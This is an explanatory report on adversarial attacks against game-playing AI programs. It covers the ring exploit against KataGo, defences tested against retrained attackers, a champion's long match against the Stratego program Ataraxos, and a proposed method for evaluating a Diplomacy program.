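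The new attacker lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often falls only one move before KataGo loses the ring.

The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Visits are roughly the number of positions the program examines. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo at this setting is already much stronger than the best humans. At 10 million visits, which would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

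The attacker played over 2,300 games against the public on the server KGS and ranked at about the level of a novice. Nobody would have predicted from its rating that it could beat KataGo, or from KataGo's results against professionals that KataGo had this weakness. People had used KataGo for about three years, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited it this way.

Humans could copy the plan. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against a version of KataGo that was the strongest program on KGS. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage.

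### Fixing one attack doesn't stop the next

KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. The original attacker then won none of 50 games against a later version, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions per move. But after the attacker was trained further, it won 47% of 400 games against the same version when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The defences were KataGo's extra training, which they tested further; nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve; and a Go program they built with a transformer, a different type of neural network.

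| Defence | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra training, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers used some form of the ring. The defences helped, since all the new win rates are below the original 97%, but an evaluator who tested the defences only against the old attacker would have greatly overestimated how well they worked.

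Some attacks are much harder for people to use than others. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to copy one ring attack at 512 visits, but succeeded on his third attempt with another at 4,096 visits. The trained attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits with a third attack, which tricks KataGo into giving away two stones. Pelrine managed it only when KataGo wasn't searching ahead. A weakness like that matters less when judging how well a program plays against humans.

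These results apply to the networks Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo's developers began adding transformer networks to its main training run in August 2026. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was still vulnerable, so switching to transformers is not enough reason to assume the weakness is gone.

### Giving a champion time to find a weakness

Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer 15–1 at Stratego, with four draws. Sokota and colleagues chose a long match partly to reduce noise and partly to give Niemeijer time to find a weakness he could exploit. He knew that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt, so he could expect any plan he discovered to keep working.

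The order of the results matters in this kind of match. If Niemeijer had lost the first 15 games and won the last five, Ataraxos would have won 75% of the games, a significant lead. But the last five games would have suggested that he had found a way to beat it. He won only one of the 20 games, so there was no sign of this.

Twenty games is still a very small search compared with the one that found KataGo's weakness, in which Wang and colleagues trained an attacker for the equivalent of about 2,200 days on one graphics processor. Niemeijer's result is good evidence that a champion can't quickly learn to beat Ataraxos, but a program trained to beat it might find a winning strategy that he could then copy.

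Evaluators could use both methods on a Diplomacy program. They would freeze the program, train exploiters against it, then give the exploiters' games to human experts and let them practise. The experts would then play a fixed number of games with one copy of the program at each table, and only these games would count. Evaluators could compare the program's score in these games with its score against similar players who hadn't studied it, to see how much an informed opponent can gain.
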